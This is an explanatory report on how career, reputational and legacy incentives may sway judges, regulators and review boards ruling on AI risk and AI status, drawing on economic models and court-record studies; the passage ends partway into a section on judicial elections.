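# How Personal Incentives Shape Rulings on AI Risk and AI Status

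## Who rules on AI questions and what they stand to gain or lose

Judges, regulators and review boards now decide questions about artificial intelligence (AI), from whether a model is too dangerous to release to whether a program can be an author. A ruling here means any binding or influential decision on such a question by a court, an agency or a panel that reviews safety or ethics. Rulings can also affect the people who make them, including their jobs, their standing with colleagues and, in some cases, their place in history. Researchers have measured for decades how much such concerns sway judges and officials in other fields, but whether they sway rulings on AI is a newer question.

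Some rulings concern risk, meaning whether an AI system or its developer is dangerous enough to restrict, delay or hold liable. For example, an appeals court voted two to one to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Other rulings concern status, meaning what an AI system counts as in law or morals, such as a product, an author, a speaker or a person. In March 2026, the Supreme Court left one such ruling standing when it declined to hear a case about a machine's claim to authorship (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

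A single lawsuit can involve both AI risk, such as liability for harm, and AI status, such as whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), a short survey of litigation by two undergraduates at the University of Florida, describes a wrongful-death case against the chatbot company Character AI. A federal court let the negligence claims go ahead and was wary of treating the chatbot's output as protected speech. The liability claims might have failed if the output had counted as speech.

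Risk rulings and status rulings differ, though, in what people can later blame the decider for. If an official clears a model that then helps someone cause a disaster, everyone can see the mistake. Blocking a safe model is a much less visible mistake. In a status case, no accident can prove a judge wrong about whether a machine was an author, so the judge's reputation depends on what lawyers, journalists and later scholars think of the reasoning.

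Both kinds of question can leave the decider a lot of discretion. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers who join the voluntary scheme then give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines a covered frontier model. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's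 *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside reviewer to catch errors.

Chelle and Ahmad find that judges mostly extend existing doctrines to AI, and that the results are consistent in employment discrimination but much less so in speech, privacy and authorship. They compiled their own set of major cases, so this is more an impression than a measurement.

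When legal rules are loose, other influences can affect rulings more. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a statistical study of the US federal courts, found that ideology influences judges least in trial courts, more in appeals courts and most in the Supreme Court. They attribute this largely to the cases each court hears. Many trial-court filings lack even arguable merit, while the Supreme Court picks disputes that legal reasoning alone often cannot settle. A novel AI case may be similarly hard to settle in any court. But this finding concerns ideology, and applying it to career worries requires a further inference.

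### The deciders

The president appoints federal judges in the United States, with the Senate's consent, and they serve for life. Congress can remove them only by impeachment and cannot cut their pay. Epstein and colleagues, including Posner, who was then an appeals judge, treat such a judge as a worker in an unusual labour market, where promotion is uncommon, demotion practically never happens, and the main way to earn more is to leave for private practice. In a letter they quote, the economist Andrei Shleifer wrote that "just about anything can move these judges when incentives are so weak." He suggested that one such influence was the wish for attention and popularity, which might lead a judge to do what the media want.

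Most state judges have to win elections to stay in office, as Epstein notes in *Some Thoughts on the Study of Judicial Behavior*. In 2025, a Georgia trial court with elected judges rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT. Federal magistrate and bankruptcy judges are instead appointed by other judges, for terms of eight and fourteen years respectively. A magistrate judge who wants a second term therefore has to keep the respect of the trial judges on the same court.

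Political appointees at regulatory agencies have recently become easier to dismiss. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, serve seven-year terms, and by statute the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), the president may now also remove the heads of many other "independent agencies" at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* counts at least eight such agencies whose members had sued over their dismissals. A commissioner who rules on an AI company's conduct still has a seven-year term, but now needs the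 president's continued approval to complete it.

Career staff are hired through the civil service, paid on public pay scales and usually harder to dismiss, but their bosses can change quickly. One example is the Commerce Department's small AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The department hired a director in April that year and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information.

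Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Some critics fear that the center will tone down its findings in deference to the tech industry, while others expect its closeness to the president to bring it prominence and perhaps money. This is evidence that the testers are exposed to pressure, but not that they have changed a test result. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if they had, because the center has stopped publishing its research.

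Appointees and career staff can both go on to work for the firms they used to regulate, and people from those firms also take government jobs. This movement is called the revolving door. Leading AI developers pay technical staff far more than any government does, so the incentive to move to industry is probably strong, at least for people who can test a model.

Review boards are the most varied group. A government panel usually consists of outside experts picked by an agency. They serve part-time for little or no pay and keep their main jobs, so the next research grant or consulting contract may matter more to them than the panel seat. A company's safety board answers to the directors, shareholders or trust that appoints it, and the company pays its members, sometimes partly in shares. Outside evaluators, who test a developer's models, depend on grants, government contracts or fees. They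 need the developer's permission to examine anything unreleased, so an evaluator who embarrasses a developer risks not being invited back.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers do not depend on developers' money because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. But they already work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they have a reason to please the department.

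### Three incentives, and what they are not

A career incentive is the wish to be promoted, reappointed, re-elected or hired elsewhere later. A reputational incentive is the wish to be well thought of now by a particular audience, such as peers, politicians, industry or the press. Naming the audience is important because one ruling can raise an official's standing among safety researchers and lower it among investors. A legacy incentive is the wish to be remembered favorably after leaving office, by people who may not have been born yet and who cannot offer the official a job.

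These categories only partly match those in the literature on judges. Epstein lists five personal motives: job satisfaction, "external satisfactions" such as prestige and celebrity, leisure, income and promotion. Epstein and Knight use the same five in *How Personal Motivations Affect Judges' Decisions*. Promotion is a career incentive and the external satisfactions are mostly reputational, but legacy is not on the list. Leisure fits none of the three categories, but studies of AI rulings have to account for it. According to Epstein and colleagues, judges themselves largely created the doctrines that let them dismiss a suit early, such as standing and ripeness, partly to reduce their workload. A judge who uses one of these doctrines to dismiss a novel AI case may just be trying to save work.

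A hypothetical ruling helps to separate the three incentives from other explanations. Suppose a country requires official approval for new AI models, and an official named Marsh must decide on a model called Kestrel. In one laboratory trial, novices with access to Kestrel did somewhat better at a dangerous biology task, but in a second trial the model made no difference. Marsh refuses to approve Kestrel.

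| Explanation | Why Marsh refuses | What would have led her to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Career incentive | The minister who decides on her reappointment has promised to be tough on AI | A minister who wants fast releases |
| Reputational incentive | Safety researchers whose opinion she values would think less of her for approving | Certainty that those researchers would never learn who decided |
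| Legacy incentive | She hopes that histories of AI will credit her with holding the line | Certainty that nobody would remember the case |
| Direct financial stake | She owns shares in a rival of Kestrel's developer | Selling the shares |
| Ideology | She believes that companies should have to prove their products safe | A change in her political views |
| Honest disagreement | She thinks the first trial was the better designed | A serious flaw in the first trial |

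Career incentives and financial stakes can be hard to separate, because a job offer is worth money. Under US conflict-of-interest law, a federal official may not take part in a matter that affects a company in which she holds shares or with which she is negotiating a job. The law does not cover an official who only hopes the company will hire her later.

Ideology can also be mixed with ambition. Epstein notes that a judge may want promotion partly because higher courts have more influence over the law. Political scientists long treated policy goals as judges' real aim, but Epstein and Knight argued in *Reconsidering Judicial Preferences* (2013) that for many judges these goals may not even be dominant.

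Marsh might not know her own reasons either. She could sincerely find the first trial more convincing because the minister would like her to. But an incentive doesn't always make a ruling worse. For example, an official who wants a reputation for competence may read both trials twice.

### Why an outcome does not reveal a motive

All six explanations predict the same refusal, so an observer cannot use it to tell them apart. This is the identification problem. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Marsh is trying to get reappointed. If she was equally likely to refuse under every explanation, then by Bayes' rule the chance is still one in five after she refuses.

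Asking a judge about her motives is unlikely to help much. Epstein and colleagues describe most American judges as quite secretive and write of judges' "limited self-understanding", so they use indirect methods. Shepherd (2011), in *Measuring Maximizing Judges*, mentions that federal judges are reluctant to talk about career ambitions, and says scholars' fixation on this reluctance is one reason judicial self-interest has had so little attention.

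Comparing deciders is more informative, but it can mislead. In an early count that Epstein cites, Charles Grove Haines looked at 17,000 prosecutions for public intoxication before 41 New York City magistrates. One magistrate dismissed charges against just one of 566 defendants, while another dismissed 54 percent of cases. A gap that wide suggests that the choice of magistrate mattered a great deal, but it doesn't explain why, and some of it could come from magistrates seeing different defendants.

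Differences in the cases judges hear can even reverse a comparison between them. Epstein and colleagues count a vote to uphold a conviction as conservative. By that measure, appeals judges, even those appointed by Democratic presidents, vote more conservatively than Supreme Court justices, because appeals courts must hear many hopeless criminal appeals, while the Supreme Court takes only those with substantial merit.

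A study needs the incentive to change while the cases stay alike. Epstein and colleagues look for such a change in judges' prospects of promotion. Some appeals judges are contenders, meaning they have a realistic chance of a higher seat (the book calls them potential "auditioners"). The study compares how they vote while they have that chance with how they vote once age has ended it. Following the same judge controls for fixed traits such as temperament and training, but not for ageing or added experience, so the study also includes a comparison group of judges who were never in the running. If only the contenders change, ambition becomes the more likely cause. Contenders behaved differently, though only on average, and a similar test on trial judges who might move up to an appeals court gave weaker results.

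Comparisons are rougher when an incentive applies to a whole court system, because states that elect judges differ in many other ways from states that appoint them. The economists Alexander Tabarrok and Eric Helland, whose work Epstein recounts, therefore looked specifically at large awards to local plaintiffs against businesses from other states, which would please voters at the expense of outsiders. A judge who was simply generous to plaintiffs would also make large awards against local businesses. Awards against out-of-state businesses were higher where judges faced elections.

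If a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets roughly the same mix over time, so lasting differences in outcomes must come from the judges. Random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of ambition, though, because judges competing for promotion may also be abler or more conventional than their colleagues, and either trait could affect their votes. An experimenter can randomise the incentive itself, for instance by telling half the participants that a superior will read their decisions, but these experiments usually involve invented cases and small stakes.

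Few studies apply any of these designs to people who rule on AI. The rulings are few and mostly recent, the NSA's benchmarking is classified, and it is hard to build a comparison group from one three-judge panel and one agency director. Most of the usable evidence therefore comes from older fields. It includes formal models of people who care what others infer about them, the records of judges and agencies, the employment histories of regulators who moved to industry, and experiments with judges, auditors and experts. How well a finding applies to someone ruling on AI depends on whether that person faces a similar reward. Evidence on judges who hope for promotion applies fairly directly to a federal judge with an AI case, but much less to an evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test the next model.

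## What formal models predict

Economists who model judges assume that judges want roughly what other people want. The best-known version of this idea is Posner's *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?* (1993), subtitled "The Same Thing Everybody Else Does". *Justice without Romance* (2020), a history of the field, traces such analyses back to the early 1970s. In Posner's model, an appeals judge divides time between judging and leisure, and cares about income, reputation, popularity, prestige and avoiding reversal. The judge also enjoys voting on cases for its own sake, a bit like a theatregoer taking sides among the characters in a play.

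In the labour-market model of Epstein and colleagues, a judge who disagrees only mildly with the majority may go along with it, because dissenting takes effort, makes colleagues revise their opinions in response and can cause bad feeling. This could help explain why the US Supreme Court decides more than 30 percent of its cases unanimously. Many earlier studies implicitly assumed that judges always vote for the outcome they prefer, which should make unanimity rare on a politically divided court. Under this model, an appeals panel's unanimous ruling on AI could include a judge who would have decided the case differently alone.

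Predicting which way judges will rule requires knowing what they want, who is watching, and what those people will conclude from the ruling.

### Career concerns

In a career concerns model, a person makes decisions partly to influence what others infer about their ability or loyalty. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first appeared in 1982) presents the standard version, which is about a manager at a firm.

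The manager's output each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability. Employers see only the output, and no contract ties pay to it. They set next year's wage according to how able they think the manager is. They subtract the effort they assume the manager made, then attribute any remaining surprise partly to ability and partly to luck. If they are as unsure about ability as about luck, they attribute half of the surprise to ability. An extra unit of output then raises their estimate by half a unit, so the manager has a reason to work hard even without a bonus. Employers allow for this effort, so it doesn't fool them, but a manager who slacked off would look less able than they were.

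This incentive weakens as the record gets longer. After nine years of results, a surprise in the tenth year changes the estimate by only one-eleventh of the surprise's size. The model therefore predicts that a new official will worry more about appearances than one close to retirement.

Rulings are harder to assess than a manager's output, because outsiders may never learn whether a ruling was right. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, notes that Holmström assumes there is a "safe action", after which nobody learns the true situation. Refusing to release an AI model is often a safe action in this sense, since nobody sees what the model would have done. An official who doubts her own judgement may find refusal attractive for that reason.

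### A worked example

Marsh, the hypothetical official from earlier, must decide whether to release the model Kestrel. In this example, society loses 100 if she releases a dangerous model and 5 if she holds back a safe one. If *p* is the probability that Kestrel is dangerous, the expected loss is 100*p* from releasing it and 5(1 − *p*) from holding it back. Releasing it is the better choice when 100*p* is less than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below 5/105, about 4.8 percent.

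Marsh herself would lose 20 in blame from a disaster but only 0.2 from a needless delay, because few people would notice the delay. If she considers only her own losses, she releases Kestrel when *p* is below 0.2/20.2, or about 1 percent. At a 3 percent chance of danger she would refuse, even though society's average loss would be 3 from release and about 4.9 from refusal.

Now suppose that the developer protests loudly, or that Marsh hopes to work there one day, so that her loss from a needless delay is 4. Her threshold rises to 4/24, or about 17 percent, so she would now release a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cause society an average loss of 10, compared with 4.5 for refusing.

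If half of all disasters would strike after Marsh has left office, when nobody would blame her, her expected loss from a dangerous release falls from 20 to 10.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a dangerous release | Loss from a needless delay | Releases if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Marsh, with no pressure from the firm | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| Marsh, with pressure from the firm | 20 | 4 | 16.7% |
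| Marsh, no pressure, half of disasters after she leaves | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| Marsh, with pressure, half of disasters after she leaves | 10 | 4 | 28.6% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two losses. Society loses 20 times as much from a dangerous release as from a needless delay, so Marsh would choose correctly if her own losses had the same ratio, however small they were. If she loses 20 in blame for a disaster, she would have to lose 1 from a needless delay. A little pressure from the developer could therefore correct her excessive caution, and cutting off all contact with industry could make her decisions worse. Pressure worth 4, however, makes her too lenient.

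Public spirit would move Marsh's threshold towards society's, though not all the way. If she also felt a tenth of society's losses, she would release Kestrel if the risk were below about 2.3 percent without pressure from the firm, or about 13 percent with it. Caring what historians would write about her could also matter, because she would then count disasters that struck after she left.

These numbers are only illustrative. The records of drug regulators offer some evidence of how lopsided the blame is in practice.

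### Complaints and job offers

The worked example assumes that the firm's protest hurts Marsh. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, explains why it might. In Leaver's model, a regulator must be either tough or generous with a firm, and the right choice depends on whether the firm's costs are low or high. Only the firm knows its costs for certain. Able regulators estimate them more accurately than weak ones, and each regulator knows how able she is. Regulators want to make good decisions, but they also want their peers or future employers to think well of them. The firm announces in advance that it will publicise a regulator's mistakes only if she has been tough.

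Suppose half of regulators are able and judge costs correctly 90 percent of the time, while the other half are weak and do so 60 percent of the time. If they all follow their own estimates, outsiders learn nothing from a generous decision and still see a 50 percent chance that the regulator is able. That chance rises to 60 percent after a tough decision that turns out to be right and falls to 20 percent after one that turns out to be wrong. On average, a tough decision leaves the chance at 56 percent for an able regulator but 44 percent for a weak one, so a weak regulator's reputation is safer if she is generous.

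Weak regulators can't always be generous, though. If they were, a tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and weak regulators would want to be tough too. In equilibrium, they are sometimes generous even when their own estimate supports a tough decision. This bias gets stronger as reputation matters more to them, and it disappears if outsiders learn about all mistakes or none.

Only part of this applies to AI. An electricity company can document its fuel costs, but a developer can't prove that an unreleased model would have been harmless, so its complaints are weaker evidence of a mistake. A disaster would also expose an overly generous decision even if nobody publicised it.

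Leaver compares this model with one of regulatory capture, in which the firm rewards the regulator for leniency. The two models differ on the effect of a longer term in office. In the capture model, a longer term should make capture easier because the firm and the regulator have more time to build trust. In this model, it should reduce the regulator's fear of complaints, because her reputation after she leaves matters less compared with her years in office.

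Leaver tested this on US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When costs were falling, so that a review would probably have cut prices, commissions with longer terms were more likely to start one. Where operating expenses were lowest, a six-year term rather than a five-year term was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review. Where expenses were highest, there was no change. An extra year of term length was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. These results fit the theory that regulators fear complaints better than the theory of regulatory capture. Leaver adjusted statistically for states choosing their own term lengths, but the evidence comes from a single industry.

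The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from a 1972 argument by the economist George Hilton, which Leaver recounts. Hilton thought that regulators who didn't expect reappointment would keep firms from complaining, in the hope of being hired by them. This is close to the collusion hypothesis about the revolving door, in which an official goes easy on a firm in return for a later job.

The skill-building hypothesis is more favourable to the revolving door. Officials may study an industry more closely because firms will later pay for their expertise, and the public benefits from it in the meantime. Yeon-Koo Che's *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) models both skill-building and collusion, and finds that even collusion can make officials work harder. A firm has no reason to pay an official to keep quiet unless she has found something, so an official who hopes for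 a deal has to investigate. Whether the public gains depends on how many of the findings are still disclosed. Che concludes that some tolerance of collusion may be the best policy.

In Marsh's case, collusion would raise her threshold for the firm she wants to join. Skill-building would not change her threshold but would give her a better estimate of the danger from any firm's model. She might be tougher than her colleagues if toughness showed employers that she was good at her job. Employment records can help distinguish these hypotheses.

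### Following others or contradicting them

Officials who want to look competent may copy each other. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) model managers who make the same kind of decision one after another. Smart managers get useful information and the others get noise, but no manager knows which group they are in. If smart managers tend to get the same information, a manager who disagrees with an earlier one risks looking like the one who got noise. If both make the same mistake, observers are more likely to blame bad luck. A manager may therefore ignore good private information and copy the earlier decision.

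Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart managers to make similar errors. In a published comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose two reviewers assess an AI model in turn. Everyone initially thinks the model has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and each reviewer runs a private test that is right 70 percent of the time on average. The first reviewer gets a reassuring result and approves the model, which raises the chance that it is safe to about 78 percent. The second gets an alarming result, which brings the chance back down to 60 percent. The model is still more likely to be safe than not, so a reviewer who just wants to turn out right will approve it too. Similar errors are necessary for herding only when the starting chance is exactly 50 percent.

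With the losses in Marsh's example, the second approval would be a serious mistake, because a 40 percent chance of danger is far above the 4.8 percent threshold. Reviewers who only want to be right most of the time ignore how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a newer model and tests it by comparing award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability. The model predicts that people with a high reputation will herd less, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad outcome. It also predicts more herding when experts have highly correlated information. AI evaluators may have such information if they run similar tests on the same few AI models.

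For judges, Levy predicts the opposite of herding. In this model, judges know how able they are, and earlier rulings give everyone some indication of the right answer. An able judge has more reason to trust her own reading of the law, so observers see departing from earlier rulings as a sign of ability. Less able judges then depart from them too often to look able. But the losing side is more likely to appeal such a ruling, and a reversal damages the judge's reputation, so the least able judges don't take the risk.

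Levy defines ability as the chance that a judge reads the law correctly, and assumes that every level from 50 to 100 percent is equally common. A judge whose ability is above 62.5 percent then always follows her own reading, however reliable the earlier rulings are. For example, suppose a judge who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees with a line of rulings that has a 95 percent chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the earlier rulings still have an 89 percent chance of being right given her disagreement, but she contradicts them.

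The effect should be small in an AI case that raises a new question. When earlier rulings give little information about the right answer, Levy's careerist judge behaves almost like one who cares only about social welfare. Showing off should become a bigger problem once several courts have answered the same question.

Other scholars expect ambitious judges to be more cautious. *The Economic Analysis of Judicial Behavior* (Epstein and Knight 2017) contrasts Levy's view with a 1976 argument by William Landes and Posner. They argued that if judges kept rejecting existing doctrine, their own rulings would be worth less as precedents, and higher courts might reverse them. Levy also mentions a model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum in which judges follow earlier rulings too much simply because they want to get the answer right.

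### Accountability and transparency

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) analyzes when it is better to have officials whom nobody can vote out. In their model, an official knows more than the public about which of two policies is better, but may not share the public's goals. She values both staying in office and choosing the policy she believes in. Maskin and Tirole call the second motive legacy, although it has more to do with acting on her convictions than with fame.

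If voters re-elect officials who choose the popular policy, an official may pander to them. For example, suppose choosing freely is worth 10 to her each term, holding office for a second term is worth an additional 5, and she values future benefits at 90 percent of present ones. If she panders now, she gives up 10 but gains a second term worth 13.5 (90 percent of 15), so she panders.

An official with life tenure has no reason to pander, but the public cannot remove her if her goals are bad. Maskin and Tirole therefore favour unaccountable officials for technical questions, especially when the public knows little and takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right. Many questions about AI risk fit this description. Questions about AI status depend more on values, which strengthens the case for accountability. But Maskin and Tirole also see a role for judges in protecting minorities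 from the majority. *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss commissioners at will, which made them more like the accountable officials in the model.

Even life tenure may not remove all pressure on judges. Epstein and Knight cite limited evidence that elected politicians attack courts whose members took office under an earlier regime, and that the judges eventually give in. They suggest that a nonrenewable term may protect judges better.

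Transparency is another possible remedy, but it can backfire. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between showing what an expert did and showing how it turned out. Information about results helps others judge the expert. Information about actions can lead her to do what people expect of an able expert, even when her private information favors a different choice. Someone who evaluates AI systems could face this problem if her recommendations were public but nobody later checked whether they were right.

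Gilat Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007) studies groups whose members want to appear competent. When votes are secret, members lean towards the outcome that the voting rule favours. For instance, if a safety board needs a two-thirds majority to release an AI model, secret voting should lead to more refusals than public voting. With the right voting rule, secret voting can produce better decisions than public voting.

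In Levy's model of judges, letting people who know more law decide on promotions can even be harmful. Senior judges can tell whether a ruling was right without waiting for an appeal, while non-lawyers can't. If non-lawyers decide, a weak judge who follows earlier rulings is less likely to face an appeal that would expose her. If senior judges decide, following earlier rulings no longer hides her mistakes, so she has more reason to show off by departing from them. Strictly enforced precedent also makes the problem worse, because if the higher court sometimes reverses correct rulings to protect precedent, a reversal is weaker evidence of the judge's ability.

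Leaver, by contrast, found that full disclosure removes the bias. The results may differ because Leaver's model assumes that both answers are equally likely at first, so neither decision looks especially bold. Researchers have since tested some predictions about transparency on real committees.

### What could prove the models wrong

| Mechanism | Main audience | Predicted effect on rulings | Evidence against it |
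|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Press and politicians | Too many refusals | Officials are no more cautious when a disaster would be easy to trace to them |
| Fear of complaints | Peers and future employers | Weaker officials are too lenient | Officials are no more lenient towards firms that can expose their mistakes |
| Collusion | One future employer | Leniency towards that firm | Officials treat the firms they later join like any others |
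| Skill-building | The whole industry | More thorough scrutiny | Officials with good job prospects in industry are no more thorough than others |
| Herding | People judging the official's ability | Copying earlier decisions | Officials agree just as often when they can't see each other's decisions |
| Showing ability | People who decide on promotions | Too many breaks with earlier rulings | Judges who hope for promotion contradict earlier rulings no more than others |
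| Pandering | Voters or the appointing politician | Popular decisions | Decisions don't change as reappointment approaches |

Critics often object that models like these can explain anything. Epstein and Knight cite the political scientist Peter Ordeshook's warning that an explanation becomes a tautology if researchers don't specify the judge's goals, because they can always say she wanted to do exactly what she did. Having many models makes this easier, since researchers can attribute a ruling that follows earlier ones to herding and a ruling that contradicts them to showing off.

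Researchers can answer the objection by naming the audience and the reward before they look at the rulings, then predicting how behaviour will change with the reward. Leaver's test did this with term length, and the prediction based on capture failed. Levy's model also has testable predictions. Judges with stronger career concerns should face more appeals and reversals when they contradict earlier rulings, and the judges most likely to be promoted should be those who contradict earlier rulings and are then upheld on appeal.

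## Court records: promotion, re-election and later jobs

Lower-court judges don't control when seats on the US Supreme Court open, and only a few have a realistic chance of filling one. Black and Owens (2016), in *Courting the President*, used these facts to test whether ambition changes how federal appeals judges vote. They compared how contenders for the Court voted during vacancies and at other times, then did the same for judges with no realistic chance of a seat.

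The contenders are sitting appeals judges who appeared on a president's formal or informal short list. A vacancy lasts from the announcement that a justice is leaving until someone fills the seat. The data cover 68 contenders from 1946 to 2010.

In a summary for the legal website SCOTUSblog, Black and Owens report that contenders' chance of voting for the president's ideological position rose from 42 percent outside vacancies to 51 percent during them. Their chance of siding with the United States when it was a party rose from 27 to 54 percent. They also became more likely to write a dissent, with the chance rising from 8 to 18 percent, perhaps because a dissent lets a judge show the White House where she stands without compromising with colleagues. Non-contenders showed none of these changes.

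### How well the vacancy result holds up

Vacancies don't occur at random across presidents and decades, so the cases that contenders hear during vacancies may differ from those they hear at other times. To account for this, Black and Owens used matching. They sorted cases into bins by seven characteristics, such as the judge's ideology, her ideological distance from the president and whether the court published its opinion, and compared only cases in the same bin. The seven did not include the judge's identity, so cases in the same bin could come from different contenders.

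This method discards every case without a match. In a 2022 draft, *The Trouble with Coarsened Exact Matching*, Bernard Black (not Ryan Black), Lalkiya and Lerner found that the method kept only 1,803 of the 4,901 decisions made during vacancies. They reran the analysis with simple regression and with five other ways of making the two sets of cases comparable. The table applies the effects they found to the original starting rates, so the last column is approximate.

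| Contender's vote | Outside vacancies | During vacancies, original method | During vacancies, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the president's ideological position | 42% | 51% | 45–49% |
| For the United States as a party | 27% | 54% | 40–42% |
| Dissent | 8% | 18% | 7–8% |

The increase in dissents disappears, and the increase in votes for the government shrinks by about half. Bernard Black and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true effects, but they have good reasons to distrust the original method. In simulations where vacancies had no effect, it produced a statistically significant one about 45 percent of the time, instead of the expected 5 percent. Some of the alternatives also gave false positives too often, about 15 percent of the time. When the researchers split the cases into ten groups by how likely each case was to fall in a vacancy, the average effect on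 votes for the government was smaller still, equivalent to a rise from 27 to about 32 percent.

The comparison with non-contenders is also in doubt. *Inference with weights* (2025), a paper about statistical precision, uses the same data as an example. In the raw data, the rate at which contenders side with the president differs by 10 percentage points between vacancies and other times. Weighting the cases to make them comparable cuts this gap to about 3 points, while the weighted gap for non-contenders is about 4 points. If judges with no hope of promotion shift just as much, the more likely cause is something else about vacancy periods, such as the cases or the president in office.

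Xu and Yang's *Hierarchically Regularized Entropy Balancing* gives more support to the original finding. Their method also balances combinations of the characteristics, and it shows contenders moving towards the president while non-contenders show no significant change. But when they tried 500 variations of a standard weighting method, the estimates for both groups ranged from negative to positive. The evidence that ambition makes judges side with the president's ideology therefore depends heavily on the statistical method.

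The shift towards the government as a party is the most robust of the three results. But neither reanalysis that included non-contenders looked at this outcome, so the evidence that ambition causes it still rests partly on the original matching. A different test by Epstein and colleagues offers some support. Their "auditioners" on the appeals courts voted against criminal defendants more often while they had a chance of promotion, which in federal cases means siding with the government. A wish to seem tough on crime could also explain that result, but that would still be a career incentive.

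Ambition may affect a judge's reasoning as well as her vote. Lu and Chen (2024), in *Motivated Reasoning in the Field*, used 318,474 appeals court opinions from 1891 to 2013 to train a computer model to guess a judge's party from the cases she cited. Judges on the short list for a Supreme Court vacancy cited precedents in a more partisan way. Appeals courts assign cases more or less at random, so differences in the cases judges heard are unlikely to explain this. Selection is harder to rule out, because presidents may shortlist judges who already cite this way.

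### Promotion from the trial courts

Ambition gives judges a reason to change their rulings only if they think that rulings affect promotion. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (Davidson, Lera and Mahari, 2026) follows 2,588 federal trial judges from 1930 onwards and estimates each judge's chance of promotion to an appeals court in each year. Only 232 were promoted, about 9 percent of the total and 0.64 percent in an average year. Epstein and colleagues report that 11 percent of trial judges reach a higher federal court, and note that some recent appointees could still be promoted.

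Politics mattered most for promotion, with the odds about eight times as high when the sitting president belonged to the same party as the president who had appointed the judge. If that ratio applied evenly, a judge would have about a 1.1 percent chance of promotion in a year with a same-party president and 0.13 percent in any other year. A judge can't change who appointed her, so this doesn't reward any particular ruling, but it does mean the incentive rises and falls with presidential elections.

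A judge's record mattered less. The figures below compare judges who differ by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, on each characteristic.

| Difference between judges | Difference in the odds of promotion |
|---|---|
| More reversals on appeal | 15% lower |
| More citations from influential decisions | 26% higher |
| More published opinions per year | 43% higher |
| More rulings for the government, under Republican presidents | 34% higher |
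| More rulings for the government, under Democratic presidents | No clear difference |
| More rulings for large corporations | No clear difference |

The raw number of citations made no difference either. The penalty for reversals fits one part of Levy's model, in which a reversal damages a judge's reputation, but presidents may notice poor work in other ways without looking at reversals. Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using the random assignment of appeals. Some panels reverse more often than others, so a good trial judge can be reversed more often by chance. With only 116 promotions in that part of the study, the result was inconclusive. The penalty also disappeared when they looked only at 2001 to 2012, a period in which an earlier study had found none.

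Ideology could explain the reward for ruling in the government's favour. Republican presidents may prefer a kind of conservative judge who also sides with the government more often. The study controls for the party of the appointing president, but that wouldn't capture differences among judges of the same party. It also measures what presidents reward, not whether judges respond to the reward.

Rulings from 1988 give some evidence that judges respond to the prospect of promotion. Congress had created a commission to write national sentencing guidelines, and hundreds of trial judges had to decide whether the arrangement was constitutional before the Supreme Court settled the matter. A judge could announce her decision briefly or write a full opinion, which people involved in choosing appeals judges might read. Legal scholars who examined these rulings found that judges with a better chance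 of promotion were more likely to write an opinion.

Case mix is not much of a problem here because the judges all faced essentially the same legal question. But energetic judges may both write more and have better prospects, as the link between output and promotion in Davidson and colleagues' data suggests. The study is also better evidence about how judges seek visibility than about how they decide cases, since a judge can advertise her abilities in an opinion without changing who wins. Precedent influenced which way the judges ruled but not the particular reasons they gave, so they had considerable freedom in justifying their rulings.

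### Elections, postings and jobs after retirement

According to *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021), recent studies that compare the same state judges at different times find that their decisions change with the electoral cycle.

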